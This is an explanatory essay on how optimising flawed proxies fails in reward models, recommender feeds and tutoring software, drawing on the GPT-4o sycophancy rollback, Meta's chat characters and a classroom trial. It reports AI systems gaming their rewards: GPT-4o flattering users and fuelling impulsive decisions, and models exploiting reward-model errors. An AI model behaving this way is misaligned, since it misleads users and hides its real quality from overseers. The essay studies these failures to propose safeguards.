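More data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million would multiply the achievable gain by only about 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

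Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should decide how far to optimise based on how much data they have, so a company with delayed tests on only a few hundred lessons should optimise cautiously. They also find that the whole process resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws, which is similar to the company's problem with its 100 lessons.

Optimising a flawed proxy can make the real outcome improve and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A quiz that gives every lesson ten marks too many, for example, still ranks the best lesson first. The paper also describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, but did not make the model more precise at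 its actual task of identifying defects.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

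The new version did well on the standard tests before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The failure became clear only after the full release, when the company spent a weekend watching how people used the model and what they said about it.

The user trial was a poor check because it had the same weakness as the reward. It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which can all improve when a model becomes more agreeable. A tutoring company would make the same mistake if it trained a tutor on student ratings and then used a satisfaction survey to judge whether the training worked.

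In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics looked good.

### Meta's chat characters

Meta ran into over-optimisation while trying to increase engagement with the AI characters that people can chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. In this case, optimising a proxy for engagement failed to raise engagement.

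Meta used reward models, trained mainly on human comparisons of replies, as the proxy. It measured how often a reward model scored a new version's reply above the old version's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a seven-day trial of version 12, the share of people who engaged barely changed, and those who engaged did so 2.9% less.

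Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a range where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a figure above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. Gao and colleagues' curves show why a very high score is suspect, since beyond some point a higher proxy score is a sign that the model is exploiting the proxy's errors.

Meta had also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

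- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward would therefore favour long answers over questions.
- Many users give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and warm goodbyes are common.
- Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict a high rating from the topic without judging the reply.
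- Ratings often reflect how the user felt earlier in the conversation.

In a tutor, the bias against questions would add to language models' existing tendency to give the answer.

Fixing the reward model doesn't necessarily fix the behaviour. When Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the chat model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

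### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

Adding worthy content to a feed that still optimises engagement can also cause problems. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the campaign had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

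Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The campaign would have looked successful if judged by the share of people who received a reminder, which rose from 2.3% to 18.5%.

Their explanation is that the recommender learned from users' reactions that some of them liked celebrity videos more than it had predicted, so it changed what it showed them. The changes outlasted the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9% and the share about books and reading fell by 2.4%. Educational videos kept their share of recommendations, but their share of plays fell by 0.8%.

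The rise in use is better established than this explanation. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% over those eight weeks, much less than the share of games did. If the reminders affected only the people who saw one because of the boost, those people's late-night use must have risen by about 93%, which is a very large response to one clip of under 30 seconds, even if the recommender amplified it.

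If a platform boosts lessons for a week and viewers enjoy a physics lesson because a famous actor presents it, the recommender may learn to show them more videos of the actor.

### Creators who write for the ranking

People who make content also adapt to what a platform rewards. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this with language models in place of real creators. One model ranked documents that answered the same query. The researchers used simple statistics to identify five features associated with a top ranking, such as length or the number of quotations. Another model then rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to match those features, and the process repeated for 20 rounds.

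A third model scored the documents' quality. At the start, documents that matched the winning features tended to be slightly better. This correlation fell in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. In web search, it fell from about 0.20 to 0.10. When documents were rewritten to match randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three areas tested, so rewriting alone doesn't explain most of the decline.

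The documents didn't clearly get worse, as their average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. A ranking can therefore become a worse guide to quality before users notice any decline in what they read. The simulated creators had unusually clear information about what the ranking favoured, and real creators might adapt more slowly or in cleverer ways.

The same process could begin on an educational feed once creators learned that the platform tests viewers on one main point per video. They might repeat that point six times and leave out the explanation. Viewers would then answer the test question correctly a week later but be unable to use the idea.

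### Students who work around the exercise

Students can also raise a proxy, often just by trying to finish their work. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may ask a tutor for the answer or click through hints without much thought. Copied answers can then inflate a knowledge-tracing estimate of what they know.

NUMI, the mathematics program that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested, makes gaming harder. Its first hint is a choice between two possible first steps, one of which reflects a common mistake. The help button then disappears until the student has attempted two more questions. The trial didn't test these limits separately, so it can't show how much gaming they prevented.

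A study in March 2026 tested a popular proxy for mastery, three right answers in a row. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used NUMI for one class period. Software randomly assigned whether each pupil needed three in a row to move on, whether they had an AI tutor and which of two topics they practised. About a week later, pupils answered four new questions, two on the topic they had practised and two on the other.

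Among pupils without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three questions right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Pupils under the rule also spent 6.7 more minutes on the exercise and attempted 4.6 more questions than pupils who were free to move on, but got only 1.2 more right. A week later, they showed no clear gain over the other group.

A pupil who keeps trying can get a streak of correct answers without understanding much. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 12.5% chance of getting the first three right, but a 51% chance of getting three in a row at some point in ten questions. Other explanations are possible. Some pupils may have understood the method and then forgotten it, and time spent on the first exercise left less time for the second.

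The delayed test was short and could have missed a small benefit. But if the extra pupils who reached the streak had each become 20 percentage points more likely to answer a practised question correctly, the group's average would have risen by nearly 6 points, which a trial of this size would probably have detected.

The rule looked more promising when combined with the AI tutor. Among pupils who had to get three in a row, those with the tutor answered 40.2% of the delayed questions on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% for those without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The tutor also made pupils 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer.

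### Safeguards and the evidence for them

These failures suggest five safeguards. Only one of them, delayed tests on a held-out group, is supported by evidence from human learning. That evidence shows that the tests can detect a bad proxy, but not that using them leads to a better tutor.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Tested on human learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several proxies | One flawed signal dominates | Two scores diverged for version 12 of Meta's characters | No |
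| Ranking candidates without using the signal as a direct reward | Ratings that favour flattery | Engagement rose again in later versions of Meta's characters | No |
| Early stopping | True score falls while the proxy rises | Reward-model curves from 2022 | No |
| User-retention floor | A good course drives most students away | None from these cases | No |
| Held-out group with delayed tests | Success in practice that doesn't last | NUMI trial | Yes, for detecting failure |

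#### Several proxies

Combining proxies helps when they have different errors. Suppose the company with 100 lessons averages two measures, each with a correlation of 0.5 with learning. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a correlation of 0.63 with learning, and the top-scoring lesson beats an ordinary one by 1.59 SD, compared with 1.25 SD using one measure. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the top-scoring lesson's lead is only 1.32 SD. Likes and thumbs-up ratings are probably highly correlated, while a quiz and a two-day test should be less so.

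A lesson can still have a serious fault despite a good average score. One that reads out the quiz answers might score 5 on the quiz and −1 on a two-day test. Its average would be 2, about the same as for the best lesson that doesn't give away the answers. Rejecting any lesson that scores below average on either test would remove it, and ClinTutor-R1's veto works in a similar way.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, though one found that it didn't eliminate the problem. Simply adding more signals may not help, however, because the new ones in the GPT-4o update appear to have weakened the influence of the one that was working. The surrogate index also combines several measures, and it too needs checking against the real outcome.

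#### Ranking candidates

After version 12, Meta used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose among replies that its models had already written. The chosen replies then became training examples. These predictions still influenced the model, but they couldn't keep pushing it towards increasingly strange replies within a single round of training.

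Nie and colleagues reported that the next three versions restored the upward trend in engagement. This is weak evidence for the method because Meta also limited its reward-model scores and changed its training data to reduce emojis. Choosing among candidates isn't safe in itself. In the 2022 experiments, best-of-n produced the same rise and fall, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak. The protection comes from comparing few candidates and using a signal there is some reason to trust.

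#### Early stopping

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training sooner. It didn't improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance from that point, though this may depend on the training settings. *CHASE* also cites work in which such penalties failed to prevent severe over-optimisation.

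It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy doesn't show when the true score has peaked. Meta's 65% limit is a practical rule, but it is based largely on one failed version and may not suit other products. A tutoring company could save copies of its model from five stages of training, randomly assign students to them, and use a delayed test to find which copy taught the most. The company would need about 1,780 students to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 SD between any two copies.

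#### A user-retention floor

A company that maximises learning could end up with an excellent course that almost nobody finishes. To prevent this, it could set a minimum level of user retention and choose the version that teaches the most among those that meet the minimum.

Suppose three versions of a course keep 80%, 60% and 20% of their students, and those who stay gain 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 SD. If students who leave learn nothing, the average gains among all who started are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.10 SD. Maximising retention would select the first version, and testing only the students who finish would select the third. Requiring at least 50% retention rules out the third version, and the second has the larger learning gain of the remaining two.

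If retention is added to the reward, a large enough rise in it can make up for a complete absence of learning. With a retention floor, any retention above the minimum adds nothing to the reward, so once the floor is met, the system is not optimised to keep people online just to raise it further.

None of the companies or researchers in these cases tested such a floor, and it isn't obvious where to set one. The floor should also exclude people who leave because they have learned what they came for.

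#### Delayed tests on a held-out group

The most direct safeguard is to keep a random group of users on the old system and later give both groups a test that is not used in the optimisation. In the NUMI trial, the three-in-a-row rule was a clear success as measured by streaks, and only the test a week later gave a reason to doubt it. The sleep-reminder study similarly found effects on use that lasted two months, which a one-week trial would have missed.

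The questions on the delayed test should change regularly. If the same five questions decide every release, designers will gradually learn which changes raise scores on those five, and the test will become another proxy to exploit.

The company also needs to retest the winner, because regressional Goodharting affects delayed tests too. If it tries 20 equally good versions of a tutor on 350 students each, the top version will beat the average by about 0.10 SD through luck alone. A second trial with new students and new questions would show whether the lead was real.
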